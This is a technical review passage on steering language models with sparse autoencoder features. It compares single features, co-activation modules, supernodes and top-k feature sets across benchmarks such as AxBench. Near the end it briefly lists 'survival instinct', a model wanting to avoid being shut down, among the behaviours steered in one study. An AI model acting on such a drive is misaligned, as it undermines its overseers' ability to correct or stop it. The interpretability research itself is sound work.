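Steering with single SAE features scored 0.165 on average. The lowest score above zero is 1, so at least 83% of the answers must have scored zero because they lacked the concept, ignored the instruction or made no sense.

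For the last row, Wu and colleagues chose the feature whose activity best separated example texts with the concept from those without it. This greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. Yanovsky found a similar mismatch between activations and output in AIDO.Cell.

ReFT-r1, a method that Wu and colleagues introduced, scored more than three times as high as the SAE features. It also steers by adding one direction to the activations, so one well-chosen direction can be enough. This is only a partial argument against feature sets, because adding several features at fixed strengths in one layer also adds a single direction, their weighted sum. A good sum might be closer to the ReFT-r1 direction than any single feature is.

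Wu and colleagues blame part of the poor result on the labels, which tend to describe individual tokens rather than more abstract ideas. The benchmark takes its concepts from these labels, so a feature with a wrong label scores badly even if it steers precisely towards a different concept.

### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that the benchmark used the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which mainly respond to what the model has read, from output features, which mainly affect what it writes. To tell the two apart, they list the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction most directly promotes and calculate two scores.

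For the input score, they take up to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and note the token in each where it is most active. The score is the share of these tokens that are also on the list of 20.

For the output score, they give the model the neutral phrase "In my experience," and strongly amplify the feature. They then find whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest as the next token. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has V tokens, they calculate

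P = (1 − r/V) · p

and the output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. The first factor is close to 1 for any token near the top of a large vocabulary, so the score is roughly the probability that the feature adds to its own best token. It takes about six seconds per feature on one graphics processor and needs no examples of the concept.

One feature in layer 8 was active on words like "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. It promoted the word "hair", and at a suitable strength the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

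Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of both Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores but output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. Few features scored highly on both. Labels based on the texts that activate a feature are therefore a poor guide to many of the features that steer best.

In their first test of the output score, they counted how often a feature's 20 tokens appeared in the steered text. When they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average count rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. But this test is partly circular, because the output score already measures whether amplifying the feature makes one of those tokens likely.

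AxBench is a better test because its judge checks the output for the concept named in the label. The table shows results for the larger Gemma 2 model.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as Wu and colleagues published | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
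| LoRA, as Wu and colleagues published | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as Wu and colleagues published | 1.075 | 1.072 |

In Arad and colleagues' experiments, filtering the features multiplied the steering score by 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. They report a two- to threefold improvement, but that figure compares their filtered features with the published scores, which were lower than the scores of their own unfiltered features.

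Arad and colleagues suggest that their different sample of instructions, or an unstable judge, might explain the higher starting point. Another likely reason is the way they averaged the scores. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three scores for each answer and then averages the results, whereas Arad and colleagues first averaged each score over a concept's five test answers and then took the harmonic mean. Suppose two answers are fluent, but one follows the instruction without including the concept and the other includes the concept but ignores the instruction. AxBench gives both 0. Averaging first gives 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.2. Averaging first can never give a lower result, so the filtered features may be further behind LoRA than they appear in the table.

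Filtering also removes concepts from the test, because AxBench pairs each concept with one feature. The scores for LoRA and prompting still cover all the concepts. The output score is good at identifying features that will not steer, but it doesn't provide better features for the removed concepts. A set of features might still help with those concepts.

### Features matched to Stack Exchange tags

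Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also replaced the labels, using tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where people tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature in a layer of the larger Gemma 2 model, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active, then checked how well a high share predicted each tag. A feature scored highly for a tag if it picked out most of the posts with that tag and few of the others.

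They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. For each pair they tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions, repeatedly choosing the strength on 15 of the instructions and scoring it on the other five. The chosen strength is therefore less likely to be a lucky pick than in AxBench, which used five instructions to choose it.

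For several of the 11 sites they used, single features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. Removing the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, so most of the gain came from choosing features by what they respond to. That approach had failed in AxBench, and Arad and colleagues had found it to be of little use. It may have worked here because a feature active throughout posts about baseball responds to the topic, while many of the Neuronpedia labels describe single tokens.

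The tags were also easier concepts, since prompting scored higher with them too. That can't fully explain the features' higher scores, because the features almost matched prompting on the concept part of the score, which they had not done with Neuronpedia labels. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches between features and tags, so they tested concepts that were likely to have a good single feature. LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts and might also have done better on the tags.

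The two studies show that some single features steer far better than the AxBench average. To show that a set steers better, a researcher should compare it with one of these features. Neither study tested adding more features to a good one.

### The Eiffel Tower model

The Eiffel Tower model is an attempt to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a different landmark. Its developers first steered with a single feature, the only one in layer 15 that clearly referred to the tower.

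The right steering strength depended on the prompt. When someone asked the model who it was, it described itself as a large metal structure at strength 8 and produced gibberish at 11. When someone asked for business ideas, strength 8 had no obvious effect, but at 11 the model clearly mentioned the tower.

The developers then tested a range of strengths on 50 prompts, using the three AxBench scores. The best strength was about half the typical length of the layer's activation vector, or about twice the highest activation they had seen for the feature. Templeton and colleagues had used ten times the highest activation for the Golden Gate Bridge, but in Llama, strengths above about four times the highest activation almost always produced gibberish.

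At the best strength, the steered model averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for the instruction and 0.78 for fluency across 400 prompts. The harmonic mean of these averages is 1.0, but the overall score, calculated answer by answer, was 0.44. At least 56% of the answers must therefore have scored zero on at least one of the three measures. The feature worked on some prompts and failed on others, a problem that feature sets are supposed to fix. A plain instruction to mention the Eiffel Tower scored 1.67.

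Clamping the feature instead of adding it produced more references to the tower without harming fluency, although Wu and colleagues had found clamping less effective with Gemma. The developers also improved fluency by making the model's word choices less random and penalising repeated words.

Next they looked for more features and found 19 that unambiguously referred to the Eiffel Tower, leaving out features for Paris or for towers in general. They kept the eight in layers 11, 15, 19 and 23, because middle layers are more likely to represent abstract concepts, and dropped the 11 in layers 3, 7 and 27.

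Each of the eight features needs its own strength. Trying just five values for each would mean testing 390,625 (5⁸) combinations, so the developers used Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model that predicts the score from the eight strengths and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries a combination with a high predicted score or high uncertainty, scores one answer, updates the model and repeats. Many answers score zero, so the scores alone often don't show which strengths to try next. The developers therefore added a small penalty to zero-scoring answers, based on how repetitive and how unexpected the text was.

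Optimising two features (one in layer 15 and one in layer 19) and then all eight improved fluency and relevance in both cases, but made references to the tower slightly less common. The overall score was only marginally better than with one feature.

The developers offer two explanations. The features may be redundant, so that steering with one already has most of the effect of steering with all eight. Or the search may have missed the best strengths, because the scores were very noisy and eight strengths are hard to optimise together. The best setting for eight features is at least as good as the best for one, since seven of the strengths could be zero, but the search may not find it.

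The result with two features favours redundancy as the explanation, because two strengths are much easier to optimise than eight and the gain was still marginal. Redundancy is also plausible because the model's layers run in sequence. A change made in layer 15 is still partly present at layer 19, where it may activate the second Eiffel Tower feature anyway. Several of the same texts strongly activated both features, which fits this explanation. The developers did not check whether steering with the first feature activated the second, which would be the most direct test.

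Even if these features are redundant, the result may not apply to features in the same layer. Feature splitting happens within one dictionary, but the eight Eiffel Tower features came from four different dictionaries. The experiment also covered only one concept, and a famous landmark may be unusually easy to capture with one feature.

### Five features about coffee

Related features in one layer can be hard to choose between. Ronge and colleagues found that the five coffee features they examined in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 did not match their labels well. Across all 32 layers, they found more than 150 features with "coffee" in the label. Three of these, in different layers, had the same label, "references to coffee", but responded to different words and had different effects when the researchers steered with them.

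One of the five features in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Steering with it changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Another, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison". A researcher who included all five because of their labels would be adding a feature for things people drink to one that already worked for coffee.

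This is a good reason not to build sets from labels alone. Ronge and colleagues did not test the five features as a set, so the result isn't evidence that they would steer worse together. They conclude that trying a feature out is a better guide to its use than reading its label. That is practical for five features but slow for a whole dictionary, so quick measures such as the output score help narrow the choice.

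### Strength and side effects

A well-chosen feature still needs a suitable strength. In AxBench, greater strength always made answers less relevant to the instruction, whatever the steering method. In the earlier layers, the concept also appeared less often once the strength passed a certain point.

Greater strength doesn't reliably produce a greater effect on a given prompt either, though it does on average. In the multiple-choice audit, *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, the effect grew at every step in only about half of the cases. If strength made no difference, we would expect that in one case in six, since three effects can come in six orders. The average shift in the model's preference between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one rose from 0.164 to 0.268 as the strength quadrupled.

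The audit is also a warning about careful selection. The researchers narrowed more than 81,000 candidate features in two small Gemma 3 models to 55. These 55 helped predict the models' mistakes, and the researchers had excluded features that mostly tracked answer letters, prompt wording or other superficial patterns. They also checked how each feature's decoder direction affected the preference for the right answer.

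When the researchers changed these features in the question or the answer options, the average shift was 0.187, compared with 0.146 for randomly chosen active features. The changes corrected 0.19% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.06% for the random features. But over 41,280 interventions, they turned 35 wrong answers into right ones and 36 right answers into wrong ones. The direction of the effects was also unstable when the prompt format or answer order changed. Getting a model to correct a mistake is probably harder than getting it to mention a landmark, and there may be no single feature that does it.

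Steering with one feature can also affect text unrelated to its purpose. Ronge and colleagues suppressed a feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". In a passage about photography, the model stopped using the word "exposure" and wrote that both faster and slower shutter speeds make a picture blurry.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured a wider range of side effects. It compared 23 methods on AxBench concepts, including the two ways of choosing an SAE feature that Wu and colleagues had tried. Besides fluency and relevance, it tested knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias and resistance to harmful requests.

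No method that changes activations made the concept more prominent than prompting did without also causing more side effects overall. Side effects generally increased with steering strength. In the smaller Gemma 2 model, steering with single SAE features improved the AxBench score by less than 0.1. Yang and colleagues did not use the output score or the Stack Exchange method to choose features, so their results don't show how much damage better-chosen features do.

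It would help to know before steering which features are likely to cause trouble. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* tested this with 300 features in each of four models. It defines two measures, based on how adding a feature changes the model's scores for the next token:

- Stability is the average of |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|, where Δᵢ is the change in context i and Δ̄ is the average change. It is 1 if the feature always pushes along the same line.
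- Collateral is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on the next-token scores.

The study predicted these measures from properties that can be computed without steering, such as how close a feature's decoder direction is to its neighbours and how strongly the feature promotes particular tokens. It then steered on new texts with features it had predicted to be clean or messy. Bold marks a statistically significant advantage for the clean group.

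| Model | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral, clean and messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | **0.610 and 0.538** | **3.486 and 4.010** |
| Pythia-70M | **0.879 and 0.803** | 0.682 and 0.707 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 and 0.214 | **0.433 and 0.450** |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 and 0.212 | **0.209 and 0.281** |

The predictions were useful in every model, but they improved both measures only in GPT-2. In the two largest models, stability was low even for the features predicted to be clean, so a feature's effect in one context was a poor guide to its effect in another. These tests used one fixed strength and changed only the last token of each text, so stability might differ at the strengths people use to steer whole answers.

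The best predictor also varied by model. In GPT-2, it was how close a feature's decoder direction was to its neighbours, and features with close neighbours disturbed more of the later features. In the larger of Khan and colleagues' Gemma 2 models, features with close neighbours needed less steering strength. If both patterns hold in the same model, some of the easiest features to steer with will also have the widest side effects.

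## Steering with features that activate together

The most direct published comparison in favour of feature sets is in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers steered Gemma 2 2B with modules of co-activating features for countries, words and facts, then with only the most influential feature for each. The modules succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often. But they also changed the model in more places than the single features did, and the researchers chose the modules partly by hand.

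### Building a module from a prompt

Each module starts from a short prompt. One gives the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia as examples and ends "The capital city of China is". The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the prompt and record the activity of the SAE features in every layer, which has 16,384 of them. Keep any feature that is among the five most active on at least one token.
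2. Compare the features kept in each layer with those in the next. Link two features if their activations across the prompt's tokens have a correlation above 0.9.
3. Remove features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, because these tend to be too general to interpret. Remove features with no links as well.
4. Treat each group of linked features as a module.

A correlation of 0.9 is easy to reach in one short prompt. If two features are active only on the same single token, their correlation is exactly 1, even if they respond to different things in other prompts. The China module may therefore be little more than the rare features that the word "China" activates.

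Links can also form chains, so two features in the same module need not be closely related. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as 2 × 0.9² − 1, or 0.62. In a chain of four such links, the correlation between the first and last features can be negative.

A prompt produces many modules. Deng and colleagues ablated each one and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Usually only two or three modules had a large effect, and they had to decide which of these represented the country and which the fact. For countries, they picked the modules whose ablation changed the answer in the most sensible way. This method failed for their other tasks, so they merged several modules that seemed relevant instead.

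They then compared modules from different prompts. The main China modules from the capital and currency prompts were identical. For countries and translation, they kept only the features that appeared in every prompt about the same concept or relation.

### From China to Nigeria

The unmodified model completed the prompt about China's capital with "Beijing" at 97% probability. When the researchers ablated the China module, the top answers were still capitals, but of other countries, with "Madrid" first at 39%, followed by "Warsaw" and "Rome". When they ablated the capital module instead, the top answer was "the" at 12%, followed by "China" and "Beijing".

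For steering, they used new prompts that were plain questions without examples. One asked for the main language in China. They ablated the China module and raised each feature in the Nigeria module by 10% of its highest recorded activation. The model answered "English", the correct answer for Nigeria, with a probability of 71%. Yoruba was the second most likely answer, and Igbo was also among the top five.

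They could change the country and the fact together. For a question about China's currency, they ablated the China and currency modules and amplified the Nigeria and capitals modules, and the model answered "Abuja" (70%). When they steered a question about China's language toward Nigeria's capital, the model gave "Lagos" at 73% and "Abuja" at 23%. Its full answer named both cities, and they counted it as a success because they accepted any answer that contained a correct one.

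An increase of 10% is far smaller than the strength used in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, which fits Templeton and colleagues' suspicion that correlated features need smaller changes when steered together. But the Nigeria result doesn't test this cleanly, because modules can span many layers, where small changes add up, and the researchers removed the competing China features at the same time.

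### Success by task

The country task covered three facts about each of 10 countries. The translation task covered translations of 11 English words into Spanish, French and German. The verb task asked for the synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalised form or first letter of eight verbs. Without steering, the model answered every question correctly. In the table, the concept is the country, word or verb, and the relation is what the prompt asks about it.

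| What the steering changed | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The country results also held in the larger Gemma 2 9B, with rates of 93%, 97% and 92%.

The success rate for verbs varied widely between relations. Steering towards the first letter worked 81% of the time and towards capitalisation 31%, but steering towards synonyms, antonyms or the past tense never worked. Many of the failed outputs were nonsense, such as the programming term "AddTagHelper". Choosing a separate steering strength for each relation raised capitalisation to 50% and the past tense to 3%, but left synonyms and antonyms at zero.

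Deng and colleagues suggest that the successful modules work by promoting a recognisable group of words, such as currencies or French words. Synonyms don't form such a group, since almost any word is a synonym of something. If they are right, a larger or better-chosen module would not help, because the model handles relations such as synonymy differently.

### Modules and single features

The researchers compared modules with single features only on country facts, where modules had worked best overall.

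| What the steering changed | Module | Most influential single feature |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 96% | 83% |
| Fact | 93% | 83% |
| Both | 90% | 75% |

The single features also did well, so most of the modules' success did not require a set. The single features might have done even better if the researchers had selected them differently. The researchers chose the feature whose ablation changed the next-token probabilities most, in any direction. That is a reasonable way to find a feature to suppress, but Arad and colleagues' output score would be a more natural way to find one to amplify.

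Applying the five checks for a feature set reveals several other weaknesses. A module changes many features, often in many layers, while the baseline changes one, and the researchers did not adjust for this difference in the size of the perturbation. They also report carefully tuned strengths for the modules but none for the single features. Country steering with modules succeeded 96% of the time at a strength of 0.10, but 84% at 0.15 and 54% at 0.20. A small error in strength would therefore have erased nearly all of the modules' advantage, and a poorly chosen strength could have lowered the single features' success rate just as much. The researchers also chose the best strength using the same results they reported, which makes the modules look slightly better than they would on new questions.

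The study has no matched control sets. Most of the other modules from the same prompts had little effect when ablated, so being active together is not enough to make a set influential. But the researchers picked their modules partly for their large effects, so these were bound to have larger effects than the rest. Steering on differently worded questions is a fairer test, although the questions were about the same countries and facts.

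The members of each module were chosen because their activations are correlated, so their co-activation is not evidence that the model uses them as a unit. The 270 country-steering trials also don't provide much independent evidence, because they came from 30 questions about 10 countries. All 12 failures with modules occurred when the target was Poland or Spain. Single features failed about 34 more times than the modules, and each target country had 27 trials, so two difficult countries could account for the whole gap. The study does not break down the single-feature results by country.

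Deng and colleagues measured overlap with other behaviours by ablating the modules for one task and testing the model on all three tasks. When they tested it on the same task whose modules they had ablated, they left out questions about the ablated concept and relation.

| Ablated modules | Accuracy on country facts | Accuracy on translation | Accuracy on verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
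| Translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verbs | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The country modules are fairly specific. The translation modules affect one another more and share a few features. Ablating the verb modules damages every kind of answer, including more than a quarter of the answers about countries, so these modules must contain features that the model uses for other purposes. The researchers did not remove the shared features from the modules and repeat the test, which would have shown whether those features caused the damage. The table covers only ablation, and amplifying a module might have different side effects.

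The result may depend on the three thresholds that determine which features are in a set (five features per token, a correlation of 0.9 and activity on 1% of tokens). The study does not report how changing them affects the SAE results. In a separate experiment with transcoders, which are networks similar to SAEs that reproduce what part of a layer computes, the researchers lowered the correlation threshold to 0.7 and kept the common features. The modules became very large and overlapped considerably, so the researchers used only the features unique to each language. Steering from one translation language to another then worked 27% of the time, compared with 98% with SAEs. The thresholds may not explain this difference, because on some prompts even ablating nearly all the most active transcoder features did not change the answer.

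Some modules probably leave out relevant features. When the researchers steered from "fish" to "here" in Spanish and German, the model output the word for "sea". When they steered from "fish" to "run" in Spanish, it output "river". Features for water were apparently still active after the researchers ablated the fish module.

### Modules with misleading labels

The descriptions of a module's features often did not match the module's name. None of the modules from prompts about Spain had a feature whose description mentioned Spain. Some modules for "beautiful" included features with descriptions about Scotland, and some modules for translation languages included features with descriptions about programming. A keyword search of the descriptions would have missed these features.

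Deng and colleagues reasonably take this as a reason to group features by activity, but it also weakens the claim that sets are easier to interpret than single features. The name "Spain" comes from the prompt and the effect of ablating the module. The descriptions of the module's features don't explain the name, and nobody knows whether the Scotland features contribute to "beautiful".

A name can still be useful if it predicts what steering will do, and the names for countries usually did. However, a single feature named in the same way also gave the expected answer 83% of the time. The names for verbs were less accurate. The "sink" module sometimes produced other past-tense verbs beginning with S, such as "slid" and "sought". When the researchers tried to replace the past tense with capitalisation, the model wrote "The Past Tense Of The Word". The capitalisation module seems to put text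 in title style rather than capitalise the word in the question.

### Features for whole languages

Feature sets are well suited to choosing the language of a model's output, because a language involves vocabulary, grammar and spelling. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) searched all layers of Llama 3.2 1B for language-specific features. A feature qualified for a language if it was active on more than 10% of that language's tokens and in at least 98% of its example texts, and was less than half as likely to be active in any other language. Out of about two million features, 540 qualified across 15 languages, an average of 36 per language.

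The 10% rule is almost the opposite of the limit in the module study, which removed features active on more than 1% of tokens. The two percentages are measured on different texts, but a limit that works for countries could easily discard the features that matter most for a language.

Andrylie and colleagues steered with all of a language's features at once, in every layer. They argue that this is reasonable because the features often activate together in normal text. Suppressing a set made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on most other languages. Amplifying a set made the model more likely to write in the language, though it sometimes produced odd mixtures, such as Python code containing German sentences. At higher strengths, more of the output was incoherent.

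They did not compare the sets with single features, and later results suggest that one feature can be enough. In *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked three models to translate English sentences without naming the target language, and steered with one feature at a time. The best feature for each of five languages produced the intended language 92% of the time on average. This figure is somewhat optimistic because the best features were chosen using the same test.

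When steered with the best French feature, Llama 3.1 8B produced French 99% of the time, but its translations scored 22.6 on BLEU, a measure of similarity to a reference translation. With a prompt asking for French instead, it scored 44.0. The steered model usually translated the sentence correctly, then continued with meaningless text. A set of features has little room to improve on 99%, so it would have to reduce this loss of quality to be worth using.

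Steering was more useful when prompting alone worked poorly. In a test where Llama read a passage and question in English and had to answer in Spanish, prompting worked 29% of the time, steering with one feature 80%, and combining the two 95%.

There is some evidence that language features work together. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) ablated the two most French-specific features in each layer. In some layers, ablating both harmed the prediction of French text more than the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone. We would expect this if each feature can partly make up for the loss of the other. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect was about equal to the sum.

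In six layers, the second feature in the French pair was also one of the two most Spanish-specific features, and ablating the pair noticeably affected Spanish text in some layers. For most languages, the top feature was much more active than the second, and Deng, Wan and colleagues conclude that one feature is usually enough to identify the language.

They had more success using the features only to select which tokens to steer. They calculated a steering vector from the difference between two languages' average activations, and added it only on tokens where the original language's top two features were active. This condition let them steer three layers in a row, whereas adding the vector to several layers without it made steering less effective. Conditional steering in three layers beat unconditional steering in one layer in 21 of 27 combinations of model and target language.

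All these results may depend on the SAEs used. In *Multilingual Steering by Design*, Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) say that language control with SAEs is unreliable, partly because most SAEs are trained only on English text.

### Supernodes in attribution graphs

Anthropic's researchers group features by hand for a different purpose, to explain how a model arrived at a particular answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how the active features in a prompt influence one another and the next token. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can add to the output of all later ones. A graph often has hundreds of features even after the researchers remove its least important parts, so they combine features with similar roles into "supernodes".

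In one example, a model completes the acronym of the invented "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The acronym needs only the initial D, so these differences don't matter, and the researchers group the three features into one supernode. They might need to separate the features for another prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues also give a clear reason to use sets. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none because of feature splitting. Each feature that promoted "during" was active on only some of the prompts. Steering with one of these features might make the model write "during" in other contexts, but if only one were suppressed, the others would still produce the word.

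This is also a problem for sets built from a single prompt, because the relevant features may differ in the next prompt. A single module would not contain all the "during" features, and keeping only the features common to all twelve prompts would leave none.

The companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), includes an experiment much like the one with China and Nigeria. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gave Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers then suppressed a supernode for Texas and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento" instead. When they substituted places that were not US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly.

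Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups of features before measuring the effects of changing them, which is safer than choosing groups by their effects. But they selected the published examples from their successes, and their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They did not test whether the best single Texas feature would have worked as well as the supernode.

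The acronym example suggests that larger groups may need less strength. The supernode for adding the letter A had only one feature, and reversing its activity barely changed the answer. The researchers had to reverse it at five times the strength to see an effect. They think this is partly because the supernode was so small (the one for the letter D had six features) and partly because it affects the answer mostly through other features.

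Grouping features by hand takes a lot of work, and Ameisen and colleagues call it "inherently somewhat subjective". They tried clustering features automatically by decoder direction and by their connections in the graph, but no method produced all the groups they needed. A later LessWrong post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, proposes measuring how each feature responds to test prompts, labelling it by its pattern of responses, and grouping features whose labels match. This would at least let two researchers who start with the same graph get the same set.

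## Choosing which features belong in the set, and how many

Researchers who steer with larger sets usually score every feature and keep the top k, rather than grouping features by hand or by co-activation. Published sets range from about ten features to more than a thousand, and no size works best everywhere. The most impressive results come from small sets whose features the researchers first tested by steering, but those experiments also changed the layers and the steering strength.

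### The usual recipe

The researcher collects outputs with and without the wanted behaviour, and records how active each feature is on both. Liu and colleagues compare four common scores for choosing features from these records. Diffmean is the difference in average activation between the two groups, and SAIF is the difference in how often the feature is active. STA requires both differences to be large. SpARE uses mutual information, which measures how much information a feature's activation gives about whether the output has the behaviour.

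Diffmean and SAIF can rank features differently. Suppose one feature is active on every output, with an average activation of 6 on wanted outputs and 2 on unwanted ones. Another has an activation of 1 on 80% of the wanted outputs and is inactive on all other outputs. Their diffmean scores are 4 and 0.8, so diffmean ranks the first higher. Their SAIF scores are 0 and 0.8, so SAIF ranks the second higher.

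The k features with the highest scores then form one steering vector:

v = Σ aᵢdᵢ − Σ bⱼdⱼ

The first sum covers features that are more active on wanted outputs, each weighted by its average activation on those outputs (aᵢ). The second covers features that are more active on unwanted outputs, weighted in the same way (bⱼ). The researcher adds v to the activations at a chosen strength.

### Sets of 100 to 1,500 features

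Liu and colleagues tested this recipe on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B with three tasks. In the knowledge-conflict task, the model reads a passage that contradicts what it learned in training and must answer from the passage. The other two tasks are to write positive text in response to movie reviews and to continue provocative prompts without toxic language.

As k increased from 100 to 1,500 in steps of 100, success usually rose quickly and then levelled off or fell. None of the four scores gave steady improvement. With Diffmean, Llama collapsed and produced meaningless text, which counts as non-toxic, so Diffmean seemed exceptionally good at reducing toxicity.

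They also kept the top 50 features and added 50 drawn at random from those ranked roughly 50 to 150, repeating this 32 times. Some of these sets beat the top 100. About half of the randomly drawn features are already in the top 100, so a typical set shares about 75 features with it. If the features on either side of the cut-off were equally useful, about half of the random sets would beat the top 100 by chance. The result is therefore good evidence that the cut-off is arbitrary, but weak evidence that much better sets exist.

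### Adding similar neighbours

Liu and colleagues' fix, neighbour integrated feature selection (NIFS), starts with the top 2k features as candidates. It goes down the ranking and adds each feature to the set as a "core" feature, along with its neighbours, the candidates whose decoder directions are most similar to its own. It stops when the set has k features, then multiplies each neighbour's weight by its highest cosine similarity to any core feature.

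The table gives the average gain in success rate, in percentage points, with the range across the four scores in brackets.

| Model | Knowledge conflicts | Sentiment | Detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.2 (0.1 to 1.8) | 1.9 (1.3 to 3.0) | 2.4 (1.3 to 4.5) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.8 (0.3 to 1.2) | 1.0 (0.6 to 2.0) | 1.3 (0.0 to 4.2) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 (0.3 to 1.6) | 1.5 (−0.2 to 2.8) | 0.4 (0.2 to 0.9) |

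NIFS did better in all 24 comparisons on the two smaller models, but seven of the gains were not significant at the 10% level. Diffmean gained almost nothing on detoxification with Gemma 2 (73.77% to 73.79%) or on knowledge conflicts with Llama (68.49% to 68.57%). On Gemma 3, SpARE's sentiment score fell slightly.

The choice of score often mattered far more. On the sentiment task with Llama, SpARE succeeded 65.6% of the time and STA 45.1%, both without NIFS. On knowledge conflicts with Gemma 2, the plain difference between average activations, which needs no SAE, reached 60.3%, while the best feature set with NIFS reached 60.1%.

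Another test on Gemma 2 detoxification gives the best evidence that the neighbours themselves help. Averaged over the four scores, the success rate was 68.6% with ordinary top k and 69.9% with NIFS. It fell to 65.7% with only the core features, 66.4% with random candidates in place of the neighbours, and 66.5% with ten times as many features. The starting scores were 1 to 6 points lower than in the main results, so only comparisons within this test are reliable. Similar directions also add up to a longer vector than random ones, and the study reports no adjustment for that.

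Only some of the selected features have labels that seem relevant to the task. One core feature for detoxification was "expressions of strong frustration or anger", and its neighbours concerned profanity and negative emotions, with similarities of about 0.2. Another concerned differing perspectives in relationships, and its neighbours concerned women's health at work (0.54) and programming errors (0.44). Because neighbours are weighted by similarity, these apparently irrelevant ones keep about twice as large a fraction of their usual weight as the profanity feature does.

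### What decoder geometry predicts

One reason neighbours might help is that features with close neighbours often need less steering strength, as Khan and colleagues found. Their main measure, neighbour density, is a feature's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest decoder directions, which a researcher can calculate without running the model. In Gemma 2 2B, the rank correlation between neighbour density and the strength needed was −0.29 at layer 20 and −0.51 at layer 22, but they found no reliable relationship at layer 24.

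At layer 20, the relationship also held in a dictionary four times as large (−0.44). There it predicted the order of the features by required strength better than a quick trial that steered with each feature at strength 1 (−0.34), but it was almost no help in predicting how much strength each would need. In Qwen3, features with closer neighbours were more likely to miss the target altogether.

Co-activation was a poor predictor of how much steering strength a feature needed. In the larger Gemma 2 model, features that were active together with others seemed to need more strength, but 59 of the 75 features were never active on the 99 prompts used to measure co-activation. Among the other 16, there was no significant relationship. With so few prompts, this is only weak evidence against using co-activation to choose sets.

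Steering with a feature already pushes the activations partly along its neighbours' directions, so adding the neighbours separately repeats some of that push. This might be why NIFS usually gains only a point or two.

### Choosing by description

A set can also be too small if the example outputs don't activate every relevant feature. In *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) started with vectors made from only 50 pairs of answers for each of five behaviours, such as sycophancy and survival instinct (wanting to avoid being shut down). In Llama 3 8B, an average of about 112 features were more active on the wanted answers. A language model classified only about 8 of them as relevant, based on their descriptions.

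Wang and colleagues then searched the rest of the dictionary for features with descriptions similar to those of the relevant features but unlike those of the irrelevant ones, and added about 10 per behaviour. The refined vector is

v′ = α₁v − α₂n + α₃u

where v is the original vector, n is a weighted average of the irrelevant features' directions, u is the average direction of the added features, and the three α values are strengths.

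Across the five behaviours, the model showed the wanted behaviour 37.6% of the time without steering and 45.6% with the original vector. Adding the missing features helped more than subtracting the irrelevant ones, raising the rate to 52.8% compared with 49.2%. Doing both raised it to 56.4%.

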